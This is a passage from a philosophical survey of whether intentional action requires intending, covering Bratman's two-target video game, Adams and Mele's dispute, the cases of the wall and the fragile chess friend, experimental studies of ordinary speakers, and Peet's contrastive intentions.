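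A similar problem arises in Bratman's discussion of the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Criminal liability generally requires a voluntary act, and Moore explains voluntary acts as bodily movements caused by volitions, which he identifies with intentions to make those movements. The player could consistently have two such intentions, since she can move both hands at once. But they could not be intentions to make certain movements whatever the missiles do, because she does not know in advance which movements she will need. Her intention for each hand has to take account of where its missile is going.

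The control model must also include a wider goal, such as hitting one of the two targets, because hitting target 2 also ends the player's steering of missile 1. A defender of the Simple View can accept this and say the player intends each hit as a means to that wider goal.

Ludwig avoids the question by denying that there are two attempts to hit a target. On his view, the player is trying to hit one or the other, and she steers two missiles separately because that improves her chances. He supports this with a variation in which she wins only if she hits *both* targets. She still steers each missile towards its own target, but Ludwig thinks she is only trying to hit the two together, since if she hits target 1 alone, nothing she was trying to do has succeeded. So steering a missile towards a target is not enough for trying to hit it.

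If this is right, Adams and Mele's account applies easily, since a single intention guides one attempt that uses two streams of feedback. But the variation is not decisive. A player who must hit both targets seems to be trying to hit target 1 *as part of* trying to hit both, just as someone trying to carry two suitcases upstairs is trying to carry the heavier one. If the player hits target 1 and misses target 2, she has done part of what she was trying to do, even if she wins nothing for it.

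### Where the co-authors disagree

The joint account deliberately does not choose between these descriptions. Mele (1994), in *Desiring to Try*, says that *The Intention/Volition Debate* "skirted" his dispute with Adams over what an attempt requires. The 1989 article is similarly neutral. Its notes list Adams and McCann among those who think that every intentional action requires a matching intention, and Harman, Bratman and Audi among those who do not. Mele appears on neither list. Adams and Mele add that a person might intentionally do something that is an unintended consequence of something else she intends, and that this would be compatible with their account.

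Adams and Mele had already argued in *Analysis* in 1990 and 1991 over whether a person must *want* to do what she is trying to do. They returned to the question in three articles, two by Adams and one by Mele, in the December 1994 issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*. Adams holds that she must, because the desire motivates the attempt, helps to guide it, and makes it an attempt to do that particular thing. In his 1990 article, Mele gives the counterexample of Belton, who wants to try to solve a chess problem but does not care whether he solves it and believes that he probably will not.

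Adams replies that Belton's moves show a desire for the solution. Belton would stop if he found it, and a desire normally stops driving people once they know they have satisfied it. Adams later allowed that someone might want to *try* to quit smoking without yet wanting to quit, perhaps because other people keep nagging him. But Adams thinks that such a person could not carry out the attempt without wanting to quit, and would only be going through the motions.

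The argument from stopping is fairly weak. Once Belton has solved the problem, he has nothing left to try, so he would stop even if he had wanted only to try. Adams's complaint about going through the motions is better. If Belton shuffled the pieces without looking for good moves, he would not be trying to solve the problem. He has to reject moves that fail and follow up those that look promising. But even if Adams and Mele agreed about every move Belton makes, that would not settle whether he wants to solve the problem. Adams can say that to be responsive in this way *is* to want the solution, at least for the time being. Mele can say that trying consists in being responsive in this way, and that Belton is responsive only because he wants to try.

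Adams and Mele disagree about intention in the same way. According to Mele, Adams claims that being settled on doing one's best to do A is sufficient for intending to do A. Mele rejects this for two reasons. He thinks nobody can intend to do something while believing that she probably will not do it, and Belton has this belief about solving the problem. He also thinks an intention to do A includes motivation to do A, and Belton has no motivation to solve the problem. Only the second reason counts against Adams's claim about desire, since people can want what they do not expect to get.

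On Adams's principle, the player in the two-target case seems to intend both hits, because she has settled on doing her best with each hand. But doing her best with each hand is not quite the same as doing her best to hit target 1. If dividing her attention makes her less accurate, as in the numerical illustration, her best attempt at target 1 would be to play only the first machine. Adams could say that she does her best for each target given that she is also trying to hit the other, but his opponents could then say that this qualified effort is not enough for intending to hit either one.

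Unlike Belton, the player wants to hit each target, so on Mele's account whether she intends a hit depends on what she believes about her chances. If she believes that she will probably miss target 1, she does not intend to hit it, and a single machine would then be enough to refute the Simple View, as in Harman's argument. But if she gives herself an even chance of hitting each target, Mele's condition does not rule out her intending both hits, and the case against her having those intentions again rests on strong consistency.

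Mele's condition is weaker than the belief requirement Grice and Harman defended. It allows Bratman's cyclist to intend to stop at the bookstore even though he has no opinion about whether he will remember to stop there. However, it has the same problem with larger plans that Bratman found in the weaker belief requirement. Nora could intend to paint the shed and intend to visit her aunt, but she could not intend to do both if she believed she probably would not manage both.

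Mele later returned to the video-game case in *Intending and Trying* (2003), which discusses a dispute between Bratman and the philosopher Raimo Tuomela about intention and trying. He argues that each is partly right and partly wrong. The account Mele developed with Adams explains how an intention starts an attempt and how feedback guides it, but one can accept this explanation and still deny that an attempt to hit a target must carry out an intention to hit it.

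## Whether a person can try to do something without intending to do it

Bratman's reply to his critics works only if the player can try for each target without intending to hit it. Many philosophers think this is impossible, because they hold that trying to do something entails intending to do it. They include McCann, Adams, Ludwig and Gideon Yaffe, who writes about attempted crimes. Feis, in *Ought Implies Can Counter Examples and Intentions*, cites Yaffe's *Attempts* (2010) for a critique of Bratman's claim that people can try without intending.

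If trying to do something entails intending to do it, a player who tries for both targets intends both hits. McCann concludes that since she can rationally try for both, she can rationally intend both, and that Bratman's argument therefore fails. Ludwig, who denies that the player makes two attempts, instead says in *Let me go and try* that trying for each target would be irrational for the same reason that intending both hits would be. In "Cognitive Trying", his chapter in Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela's *Contemporary Action Theory* (1997), Adams argues only that Bratman must treat trying and intending alike, which leaves both options open.

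Adams defends the entailment from trying to intending mainly by asking what makes a movement part of one attempt and not another, a question he also raised about the smoker. When he clicks the printer icon on his screen, he is trying to print a document, even if the printer jams. Adams thinks the click is an attempt to print because the intention to print causes and controls it.

Ludwig adds evidence from language. If a policeman is trying to intimidate the man who is talking back to him, and that man is a famous professor, it does not follow that the policeman is trying to intimidate a famous professor. "Intend" works the same way, which Ludwig thinks we should expect if trying includes intending. But so do "want" and "hope". The evidence suggests that trying involves some attitude towards a goal, but not that the attitude has to be intention.

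### Pushing a wall that will not fall

Nobody disputes that people try to do things at which they will almost certainly fail, such as guessing the combination of a safe. Holguín and Lederman go further and argue that people can try to do what they are certain they will not do. Suppose you are standing in front of a brick wall and are sure that no amount of pushing will bring it down. You might still try to push it over, for exercise or to prove that it cannot fall. Holguín and Lederman think it intuitively clear that you would not intend to push it over. They also give an argument, which runs as follows:

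1. You are trying to push the wall over.
2. You are certain that you will not push it over.
3. A person intends to do something only if her beliefs leave open that she will do it.
4. So you do not intend to push the wall over. (From 2 and 3.)
5. So trying does not entail intending. (From 1 and 4.)

Premise 3 links intention to belief, but it requires only that a person not rule out success, so it is much weaker than Grice and Harman's belief requirement. Bratman could do without it, because strong consistency gives nearly the same result. If your beliefs about the wall are true, you cannot carry out an intention to push it over, so you would normally be irrational to have one. But pushing the wall for exercise does not seem irrational. In this respect, the wall case is a simpler version of the two-target case, with one goal instead of two. Because this argument relies on strong consistency,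 philosophers who doubt that principle may not accept that you lack the intention.

McCann and Adams reject premise 1. They say you are only acting as if you were trying to push the wall over or, in Adams's phrase, going through the motions. Holguín and Lederman give three answers.

Suppose you push against a wall and, to your surprise, it falls. It would be strange to explain that you weren't trying to push it over and were only acting as if you were. It would be more natural to say that you were trying, but only because you were sure it wouldn't fall. If you had been demonstrating the wall to shareholders of the company that builds it, and had only pretended to try, the demonstration would have been a fraud.

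They also point out that anyone who is trying *as hard as she can* to do something is trying to do it. We readily tell people to try as hard as they can to do something everyone knows they can't do, especially when we want them to see that they can't.

Their remaining answer compares "try" with "decide". If you are certain that the wall will not fall, you cannot properly say that you have decided to push it over, though you can say that you will act as if you had decided to. If listeners charitably took "she is trying" to mean "she is acting as if she were trying", we would expect them to read "she has decided" in the same way. They don't, so anyone who gives this reply needs to explain why "try" is different.

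McCann suggests that "try" has a secondary sense, in which a person who reaches for a ceiling she cannot touch is "trying" to touch it because she does just what she would do if she really were trying. Holguín and Lederman reply in an earlier draft of their article that if the word had two senses, "you did *not* try to push the wall over" should be true in one of them, but it sounds simply false to them.

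The shareholder example is less decisive than it looks. The demonstration would also be honest if you pushed as hard as you could, in the way most likely to topple the wall, and Adams could say that this is all you were trying to do. In his chapter, Adams makes a similar point about someone who tugs at a weight she believes she cannot lift. He says she is trying to pull mightily at it, but not to lift it. The comparison with "decide" is harder to answer, because it is evidence that we mean what we say when we say the person at the wall is trying.

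Adams tests the idea with more extreme cases. A man on a ledge at the widest point of the Grand Canyon will die if he stays there, and he knows that he cannot jump across. If he leaps, Adams says, he is not trying to reach the other side. Adams also changes an example of Ludwig's in which a man who believes his car's battery is dead turns the key to satisfy an angry neighbour who wants the car moved. In Adams's version, the man remembers that he has taken the battery out. Adams says the man can turn the key to placate the neighbour but cannot be trying to start the car. McGinn, in *Trying*, similarly denies that anyone can try to jump to the moon while believing it impossible.

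Holguín and Lederman have a different explanation. They think people sometimes seem unable even to try to do something because they haven't thought of a way to try. If we ask someone to try to lift a rock while staying still, she may say that she doesn't know how. But if we ask her to try to lift it with her mind, she will probably stare at it, scrunch up her face and imagine it rising. They even think that a teacher who knows it is mathematically impossible to trisect a 60-degree angle with a straightedge and compass can try to do it in front of a class.

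This explanation doesn't fit the man on the ledge, who has already thought of jumping. But his reasons also differ from those of the person at the wall, who gets her exercise whether or not the wall falls. He has no reason to leap except to get across.

### Ludwig on intending the impossible

Ludwig accepts that people can try to do what they believe is impossible, but he keeps the entailment. He rejects premise 3 instead, and says that you can also *intend* to do what you believe you cannot do.

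In one of Ludwig's examples, a friend insists that Ludwig, an office worker who has never played softball, could hit the ball more than 50 metres if he tried. To prove the friend wrong, Ludwig swings hard, and the ball goes 55 metres. He then finds that he can do this consistently. Ludwig concludes that he tried to hit the ball that far and did so intentionally, although he had believed that he couldn't. The Simple View then implies that he intended to.

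This last step cannot persuade anyone who doubts the Simple View. A critic who accepts premise 3 will say that Ludwig intentionally hit the ball more than 50 metres without intending to, which would make the softball case a counterexample to that view.

Ludwig has a more general argument, however. People usually form intentions because they want to succeed, but he thinks they can have other reasons. For example, if you want to show someone that you cannot lift a boulder, you have a reason to try to lift it. If trying requires intending, you also have a reason to intend to lift it.

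Ludwig compares this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will get the money before you are due to drink, and you may keep it even if you change your mind. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but many philosophers think you could not form it, because you know you will have no reason to drink.

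The comparison may hurt Ludwig's case. He also discusses an offer of a million euros for *trying* to run a mile in under five minutes, paid whether or not the runner succeeds. Nobody thinks it would be hard to collect that money by trying. If trying included intending, we might expect the runner to have some of the same difficulty as the person with the toxin. Ludwig could reply that the runner acts on her intention at once, whereas the person with the toxin has to intend something that they will later have good reason not to do.

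It still sounds wrong for someone to say that she intends to lift a boulder she is sure she cannot lift. Ludwig explains that people normally intend to do only what they think they have some chance of doing, so her statement would misleadingly suggest that she thinks she has a chance. But a speaker can usually cancel such a suggestion by denying it. Holguín and Lederman point out in their draft that it still sounds wrong to say that Mary intends to win but is of course certain that she won't. Yet we can easily say that she is *trying* to win but is certain that she won't. If trying included intending, both statements should carry the same misleading suggestion.

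Ludwig agrees with Adams that not every activity counts as trying to do something the person believes impossible, so he must say which ones do. If he had held the bat out as if to bunt, he would not have been trying to hit the ball 50 metres, even if it had somehow flown that far. He says the person must conceive of the activity as designed to achieve the goal. The activity can count even if she believes it will fail, as long as it would succeed in a situation close enough to the one she thinks she is in. For example, turning the key counts as trying to start a car with a weak battery. Ludwig allows that it may not count if the person thinks the car has no battery, so he and Adams are closer on that example than they first appear.

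He adds a "least resistance principle", on which a person trying to do something must, other things being equal, use the means she believes is most effective. Holguín and Lederman reply that an excellent tennis player can try to beat a weak one with her non-dominant hand. The principle does not rule out that Bratman's player is trying to hit target 1, even when dividing her attention makes her less accurate. Other things are not equal for her, because she has a good reason to give some of her attention to target 2.

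Ludwig's treatment of the boulder also fits badly with what he says about the two targets. He thinks it irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen, because a person's intentions should aim at a consistent world. But hitting both targets is logically possible. The hits are incompatible only given what the player knows about the machines, just as lifting the boulder is incompatible with what the lifter believes about her own strength. If the lifter may intend to lift it because that serves some other purpose, it is not clear why the player may not intend both hits to improve her chance of the reward. Someone who accepts both the entailment and Ludwig's view of the boulder therefore has some reason to agree with McCann about the player.

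### The fragile friend

Holguín and Lederman's other main case, which does not involve believing that one will fail, is a chess game against a much stronger friend. You rightly think she has a 99 per cent chance of winning. She will be devastated if she loses, but just as devastated if she notices that you aren't trying your hardest, and she is very good at noticing. You enjoy the game and do not care in itself who wins. Your best option is to try as hard as you can to win and hope that you lose. If she always notices when you aren't trying your hardest, trying carries a 1 per cent risk of devastating her, while not trying is certain to do so.

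Here the argument depends on a link between intention and desire:

1. You are trying to win.
2. There is no sense in which you want to win.
3. A person intends to do something only if there is some sense in which she wants to do it.
4. So you do not intend to win, although you are trying to.

Mele's Belton was indifferent to solving his chess problem, but you would prefer to lose. An opponent can still question premise 2. You choose each move because it gives you the best chance of winning, and it is hard to see why that would matter to you unless winning were your goal. If it is, perhaps you want to win after all.

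Holguín and Lederman give two answers in their draft. The first is that you may want to make those moves because they are the most likely to show your friend that you are trying your hardest. The second is that winning may be your goal simply *because* you are trying to win. If so, trying can itself give a person reasons to choose certain means, even if she does not want the result.

The second answer requires distinguishing between having a goal and wanting to achieve it, a distinction Adams would reject. We can test it by supposing that, late in the game, you notice a move that wins at once. If you would avoid the move, this suggests you were only ever trying to play well as long as winning remained unlikely. If you would play it because your friend would notice if you didn't, you seem at that moment to want to win as the lesser evil, and perhaps to intend to. But this doesn't show that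 you intended to win from the start, when the best outcome was still to play your hardest and lose. It would be strange to say that at the start you intended to win while hoping you wouldn't.

The case may also be a direct counterexample to the Simple View. Suppose you beat your friend through a clever series of moves that you worked out in advance. Holguín and Lederman assume elsewhere that people act intentionally when they succeed in doing what they are trying to do, unless they succeed by luck or in some deviant way. On that assumption, you won intentionally without intending to. Since this counterexample would involve only one goal, the consistency of your intentions would not matter. The verdict is less secure than in Bratman's case, because a win at odds of 99 to 1 may seem too lucky. Bratman's conditions for intentional action do not settle whether you won intentionally, since they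 apply only to someone who wants to do what she is trying to do.

In the version of Bratman's linked video games in Holguín and Lederman's draft, a double hit is very unlikely. They find it natural to describe the player as trying to hit *both* targets, as a means of hitting exactly one, and they cite Hornsby for a detailed defence of this description. The player does not want to hit both, and she can also be described as trying not to. If she is trying to hit both, she is trying to do something that she neither wants nor intends to do. Holguín and Lederman credit Hornsby (1995), in *Reasons for trying*, with using a version of Bratman's game to make the same point about trying and wanting.

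The chess case is more convincing. A skilled player who saw both missiles closing in would presumably steer one away, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that she was trying to hit both. Bratman says only that his player tries for *each* target. He thinks the player is under pressure not to try to hit both targets, but under no such pressure not to try for each. Adams accuses him of inconsistency, treating these as conflicting claims about the same attempts, but they concern different goals.

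### Trying to try

Holguín and Lederman mainly aim to defend a further thesis, that trying to do something is the same thing as trying to *try* to do it. If someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, you could hardly reply that you didn't try but did try to try. It is hard to see how you could have failed at trying. And if someone advises you to try to try to do something impossible, such as moving a wall, you can follow the advice by pushing on the wall.

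Ludwig agrees that trying to try to do something is no different from trying to do it, but he thinks this makes it odd to speak of trying to try. The first steps towards trying to open a door would just be the first steps towards opening it. Holguín and Lederman think it is true but unhelpful to say that someone is trying to try to open a door.

Their thesis conflicts with the entailment from trying to intending if a person can intend to try to do something without intending to do it. She could act on that intention, and so try to try, but the entailment would imply that she was not trying to do it, because she did not intend to do it. Ludwig avoids the conflict by holding that anyone who intends to *try* to open a door also intends to open it.

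The thesis also suggests a reply to one of Adams's arguments against Bratman. Suppose Bratman says that the player intends only to try to hit target 1. Adams replies that an intention to try is an intention to start an attempt, and that what makes it an attempt to hit target 1 must be a further intention to hit target 1. But if trying to hit the target is the same as trying to try to hit it, the intention to try already matches the attempt. Someone can then agree with Adams that an attempt gets its goal from the content of an intention without adding an intention to hit the target.

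One objection to the thesis uses the example of a yoga class. The teacher tells the students not to try to breathe from the diaphragm, but to let it happen naturally. One student breathes from the diaphragm with conscious effort. She is trying to breathe that way, but she is also trying *not* to try, so it may seem that she isn't trying to try.

Holguín and Lederman argue that a person can try to do something and try not to do it at the same time, and that doing so can even be rational. Their example is a darts player who has learned from long experience that he is most likely to hit the bullseye if he tries not to hit it and aims about a foot above it. When he needs a bullseye to win, he tries to hit it by trying not to hit it.

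Holguín and Lederman do not use the darts player against the claim that trying entails intending, but he would be a problem for it. If the claim is true, he intends to hit the bullseye and also intends not to hit it. These intentions contradict each other whatever he believes, so they violate even weak consistency. Yet his strategy is sensible. A defender of the claim can say that the player isn't really trying to miss. An archer who aims to the left because the wind is blowing to the right is not trying to miss the target, and the darts player may be using the higher point only to guide his throw. This description seems at least as natural as Holguín and Lederman's, so the example adds little to the cases of the wall and the chess game.

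### Paradigmatic trying and the two-target player

Holguín and Lederman suspect that the entailment attracts philosophers because it is true of ordinary attempts. In their counterexamples, people have reasons to try that are not reasons to succeed. Pushing the wall gives you exercise even if it stays up, and playing hard spares your friend's feelings only if you lose. For more typical cases, they suggest that something like the following principle may hold. If a person is rational, and all her reasons for trying to do A are also reasons for doing A, then if she tries to do A:

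- her beliefs leave open that she will do A;
- she wants to do A;
- she intends to do A.

They call this "paradigmatic trying". They do not think other kinds of trying are rare, since people often try to touch the ceiling or draw a perfect circle just to see how close they can get. But they suggest that it takes some sophistication to have a reason for trying that is separate from any reason for succeeding, and that for many animals trying may be a reliable sign of intending.

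The principle explains why the man at the Grand Canyon seems not to be trying to reach the other side. His only reason for trying would be a reason for getting across, and he has ruled that out. The principle also gives a plausible account of the darts player. He intends to hit the bullseye, because his reason for trying to hit it is a reason for hitting it. But the principle does not imply that he intends to miss, because his reason for trying not to hit it is not a reason for missing.

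Bratman's player differs from all the people in the counterexamples. She tries to hit target 1 because a hit would win her the reward, which is also her reason for hitting it. If she learned that hitting target 1 was impossible, she would leave that machine alone, whereas the person at the wall goes on pushing. Her reason for trying to hit target 2 also depends on success. She tries partly because she may miss target 1, but that possibility gives her a reason only because hitting target 2 would then win the reward.

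The player therefore meets the principle's conditions for each target. If she is rational, the principle implies that she intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, which is what a defender of the Simple View needs. If Holguín and Lederman are right about their counterexamples, a person can try to do something without intending to do it, but their restricted principle would still rule this out in the case that matters most to Bratman.

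Their earlier draft contains a reason to doubt the part of the principle about intention. A person who buys a ticket in a fair lottery is trying to win. She wants to win and knows that she might. But if she said that she *intended* to win, we would think she was joking, deluded or planning to cheat. Yet all her reasons for trying to win may be reasons for winning. The draft's version of the restricted principle implies only that she wants to succeed, which is true, while the published version also implies that she intends to, which seems false.

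A defender of the Simple View could limit the principle to goals that a person can achieve through skill. This would exclude the lottery but not the video game, in which the player steers each missile by watching its target. Bratman would have to limit the principle differently, to cases where the person is not also trying for something she believes incompatible with that goal. His opponents may complain that this simply exempts the player, but he has an independent reason for it, because on his theory intentions have to fit together into plans.

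Nora's applications for flats in Leeds and York support him. Her reasons for trying to get each flat are reasons for getting it, and her success depends partly on how well she fills in the forms. Even when limited to cases involving skill, the principle seems to imply that she intends to get each flat, though she knows she cannot get both. It seems more accurate to say that she intends to get one flat and is trying for each.

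## Side effects, routine acts and what ordinary speakers say

The two-target case is unusual because few people pursue two goals that they know exclude each other. If the Simple View is false, we might expect everyday counterexamples too. Philosophers have looked for them among the foreseen side effects of actions and among routine movements made without thinking. These cases involve no rival goals, so they do not depend on strong consistency.

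### The runner and the jump-shooter

In one of Bratman's examples, a runner intends to run a marathon and believes this will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom. He consciously notes the wear as he runs. Bratman thinks the runner wears them down intentionally but does not intend to.

His evidence that the runner lacks this intention is how the runner plans. The runner also intends to reach the track by 9 a.m. He does not want to be there by then for its own sake either, but intending it leads him to work out how to get there and guides his route in the morning. But he does not look for ways to wear down his sneakers, or check them to decide whether to run harder. If they survived the race unharmed, he would be pleased and would not have failed at anything he set out to do.

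It is less clear that he wears them down intentionally. A defender of the Simple View can say that he does so *knowingly*, which is enough to make him responsible. Bratman replies that we use the word "intentional" partly to pick out conduct for which we hold people responsible. He quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who said that people cannot escape responsibility for bad consequences they foresee by pleading that they did not desire them. But Sidgwick was defending a proposal that Bratman rejects, to count all foreseen consequences as *intended*. The remark supports holding the runner responsible, whether or not we call what he did intentional.

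Jeremy Bentham distinguished consequences that are "directly" intentional from those that are only "obliquely" so. This suggests a compromise on which a person can bring something about intentionally if she intends something else that she expects to lead to it. The runner meets this condition, but Bratman points out that the compromise still fails in the two-target case. The player doubts that she will hit target 1, so she does not intend anything that she expects to lead to her hitting it.

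Bratman's other example is a skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot. He knows that the shot requires stopping on his left foot, but he does not plan at that level of detail. He may be planning to score and then steal the ball when the other team puts it back into play. Suppose he recently injured the foot and notices himself stopping on it. Bratman thinks the player stops on it intentionally without intending to. If so, a rational person can intend an action without intending a part of it that he knows is necessary.

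This example is less convincing than the runner example. Wearing down the sneakers contributes nothing to the marathon, but the shot will fail if the player doesn't stop on his left foot. Bratman adds the injury and the player's awareness of his foot to make it clearer that he stops intentionally. These details also make it more plausible that he intends to stop that way, since someone protecting an injured foot may well plan how to land on it.

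Research on skill gives Bratman some support. In *Mindlessness* (2013), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a study of golfers by the psychologist Sian Beilock and her colleagues. Expert golfers did worse when they concentrated on their swing than when they had to count tones from a recorder, while novices did better when they concentrated. So skilled people often do best without attending to the parts of what they are doing. But a person can intend something without attending to it. For example, Nora can intend all week to visit her sister on Saturday without spending the week thinking about it.

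### Changing gear without thinking

Routine acts may seem to be better counterexamples, because people often do them without thinking about them. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Mind Out of Action*, Di Nucci discusses "automatic" actions, such as changing gear, that people perform without having to attend to them. He argues that we do not always have evidence that the person has the mental states that theories of action require.

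This would be a problem for Bratman as well as the Simple View. *Mind Out of Action* rejects both, along with Davidson's account, in favour of a "guidance view". The idea of guidance comes from Harry Frankfurt, who gave the example of a driver coasting downhill. She may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but she is still guiding the car because she is ready to step in.

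A year later, Di Nucci's *Simply, false* (2009) defended Bratman's video-game argument against five critics: McCann, Adams, Garcia, Sverdlik and Rowland Stout. This began an exchange with McCann in the journal *Analysis* that lasted until 2011. Di Nucci's examples included waking a flatmate and changing gear while driving. McCann answered that it is not at all obvious that such cases violate the Simple View. He added that the driving example has no direct bearing on the questions about rationality behind Bratman's argument, because the driver is not doing something she thought she could not do. Di Nucci accepted the second point but said that McCann had misunderstood the role of the examples.

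McCann's second point does not protect the Simple View. If a driver changes gear intentionally without intending to, the view is false, whether or not Bratman's consistency argument works. The point does limit what the example can show, because the gear change would be no evidence that the video-game player would be irrational to intend both hits.

McCann also seems right that the driver may well intend to change gear. The Simple View requires a state of mind, not a conscious thought. If the gear lever sticks, the driver will push harder or try again, just as the runner would look for another route to the track if a road were closed. By the test Bratman applied to the sneakers, she appears to intend to change gear. Di Nucci could reply that habit, together with the driver's readiness to step in, would explain the same behaviour.

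One of Di Nucci's examples suggests that habit is not enough to make an act intentional. A man is driving his partner to the airport along a road he usually takes to work. He has not forgotten where he is going, but he takes the turn for work out of habit, and his partner misses her flight. On a working day, he would have taken the same turn out of the same habit, and nobody would have called it a mistake. The obvious difference is that on a working day he intends to drive to work. This supports Bratman's claim that intentional action involves *some* intention, but it does not show that the man intends each turn along the way.

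### Asking ordinary speakers

Philosophers often defend their verdicts on such cases by appealing to what people would ordinarily say. Experimental philosophers have tested these appeals by asking people. In the best-known case, devised by Joshua Knobe, a company chairman starts a new programme to make money. He knows it will harm the environment and does not care.

According to Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* (2023), Knobe found in 2004 that in cases of this kind people readily say that someone brought about a foreseen effect intentionally, but most avoid saying that he *intended* to bring it about. This is the most important result for the Simple View, and it matches Bratman's verdict on the runner.

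McCann replied that the format of the questions affects the answers. "Did the chairman intend to harm the environment?" can sound like "Was harming the environment his aim?" A person who says no may mean only that the harm was not the point of the programme. People asked about both "intend" and "intentionally" may also assume that the experimenter wants a contrast between them. In *On Trying to Save the Simple View* (2006), Thomas Nadelhoffer argued against McCann's and other attempts to rescue the view from Knobe's findings.

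Mele and colleagues avoided moral cases and asked about simple acts that need little or no thought. They were testing the claim, made by Bumpus among others, that people do many spontaneous things intentionally without having any relevant intention. They recruited people in the United States through an online platform and analysed answers from 197 in the first study and 231 in the second. Each person read several short stories and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the first study, the statements about intention had the form "When he used his turn signal, Greg intended to do that." In the second, most used the wording "had an intention to do that right then", to make clear that they concerned a proximal intention.

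These are the average ratings for five of the acts:

| What the person did | "Intended" (study 1) | "Intentionally" (study 1) | "Had an intention" (study 2) | "Intentionally" (study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped a light switch | 6.57 | 6.58 | 5.99 | 6.14 |
| Used a turn signal out of habit | 6.07 | 5.97 | 5.62 | 5.60 |
| Braked hard to avoid a dog | 5.94 | 6.32 | 5.76 | 6.07 |
| Drove over a plastic bag he had noticed | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.18 | 4.33 |
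| Frightened a burglar he didn't know was there | 1.54 | 1.55 | 2.42 | 2.23 |

In all eight stories that the two studies shared, average ratings for intention and intentional action fell on the same side of the midpoint. Depending on the story, only 1 to 6 per cent of answers treated an act as intentional but not intended, or the reverse. The story about a driver's habitual use of a turn signal is close to Di Nucci's gear-change example, and most people said that the driver used the signal intentionally and intended to use it.

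Mele and colleagues conclude that their results fit Bratman's Single Phenomenon View, on which a person who acts intentionally must intend something. But the results fit the Simple View at least as well, because people usually said that the person intended the very thing he did intentionally. Their evidence against the Simple View comes from other sources, including Knobe's experiments.

The plastic bag is the item most like the runner's sneakers. The driver noticed the bag but did not care about it. Mele and colleagues had expected people to deny that he drove over it intentionally, but the average rating was slightly above neutral, and the answers varied widely. Ratings of whether he intended to drive over it were almost the same. So being a foreseen side effect was not enough to make the two judgements differ. The bag is unlike the side effects in Knobe's cases, which are also bad, and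 unlike the sneakers in Bratman's example, which matter to the runner.

The studies have limits, some of which Mele and colleagues acknowledge. People rated so many similar stories that they may have started to follow a pattern instead of judging each case separately. All the participants were in one country. None of the stories included rival goals, so the results do not show what ordinary speakers would say about the two-target player.

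Wesley Buckwalter and co-authors came closer to that question in 2021, in experiments on whether a person can intend to do what she believes is impossible. They found that ordinary speakers accept that she can. This supports Ludwig's view of the person who tries to lift the boulder. Bratman can accept the finding too, since he allows that people can have such intentions and says only that they are normally irrational.

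Such experiments are good evidence of how people use the words "intend" and "intentionally", but weaker evidence of the described person's state of mind. For example, most participants said that the driver who braked for the dog did so intentionally and intended to. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of intentionality*, argues that some reactions to danger only *seem* intentional, and that an automatic, powerful urge to move produces them. If this is true of the driver, most participants were wrong about her, even though they used the words in the normal way. Mele has argued elsewhere that whether every intentional action involves a proximal intention is partly a question for neuroscience.

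Word use is more relevant if the Simple View is a claim about our ordinary concept of intentional action, and Knobe's finding is then a real difficulty for it. But Bratman's argument about the runner does not depend on how people use the word "intend". Even if everyone said that the runner intended to wear down his sneakers, he would still have taken no steps to do so, and we would need another word for the state that leads him to work out how to get to the track.

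### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet tries to reconcile the Simple View with people's reluctance to say that someone intends a foreseen harm. In his main example, a billionaire offers Ben $3 million to pump poisonous gas into a house. After he has started, Ben discovers that a family is inside. He does not want to kill anyone, but he wants the money, so he keeps pumping and the family dies.

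Ben seems to have killed the family intentionally without intending to kill them. He did not look for ways to make sure they died, and he would not have tried to stop them from escaping. But he thought about their deaths and decided to go ahead, so in some sense he decided to kill them. Deciding to do something normally involves intending to do it.

Peet's solution is that intention relates a person to both an action and an alternative. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live. Like a preference, such an intention ranks one option above another and leaves open how the first compares with any others. But Peet says it also commits the person to choosing the first option over the second. It isn't just an intention to do one thing and not the other, because then Ben would intend to kill the family after all.

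Peet suggests that all intentions may be contrastive, in which case nobody ever simply intends to do A. A person who says "I intend to pay my debts" would normally mean that she intends to pay them rather than not pay them. Peet calls this an "all-out" intention. Ben has an all-out intention to pump the gas but no such intention to kill the family. On Peet's revised Simple View, a person does A intentionally only if, for some alternative B, she intends to do A rather than B. This view requires only that *some* intentions be contrastive.

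Peet applies the revised view to Bratman's two-target case. The player intends to hit target 1 rather than neither target, and also intends to hit target 2 rather than neither. These intentions are consistent because she ranks each hit above missing both and ranks neither hit above the other. All-out intentions to hit each target would conflict, because each would commit her to hitting one target *rather than* the other.

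Peet answers the objection that the two contrastive intentions add up to an intention to hit both targets rather than neither. The objection draws on cases like that of someone who intends to go to the gym rather than a party, and to the library rather than the party. Such a person usually intends to go to both the gym and the library. In Peet's counterexample, a man going out in his best suit when it may rain takes an umbrella and an ugly coat. He intends to use the umbrella rather than get wet, and to wear the coat rather than get wet, but he will wear the coat only if the wind makes the umbrella useless. If the umbrella works, he doesn't need to act on his intention about the coat. Similarly, if the player hits target 2, her intention to hit target 1 rather than neither is not carried out, but it is not frustrated either, which fits the fact that she has no reason to regret missing target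 1.

Peet also discusses a mail-bomb case from Ben Bronner and Simon Goldstein. Millie posts a bomb to a couple, intending to kill either Mr Smith or Ms Smith, and Mr Smith opens it. She seems to have killed him intentionally, though she was not committed to killing him in particular. Peet says she intended to kill him rather than neither of them. Unlike Bratman's player, Millie makes only one attempt. A critic could therefore treat her like the shooter who fires once at two targets close together, and deny that she intentionally killed Mr Smith in particular.

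A drawback of the revised view is that contrastive intentions can lack features that Bratman uses to identify intentions. They need not lead a person to pursue the goal, look for means to it, or rule out everything incompatible with it. Peet concedes that if we reserve the word "intention" for all-out intentions, the Simple View is strictly false. He thinks little of substance depends on this choice of word, because contrastive intentions would still be necessary for intentional action and play a role in planning.

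In Ben's case, that role is to help him overcome his scruples. He already knows how to kill the family with the gas, but he has to get himself to go through with it, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money. Peet argues that a belief that the family will die doesn't explain this equally well, because Ben would face a similar problem if he expected them to smell the gas and escape but had resolved to keep pumping even if they didn't.

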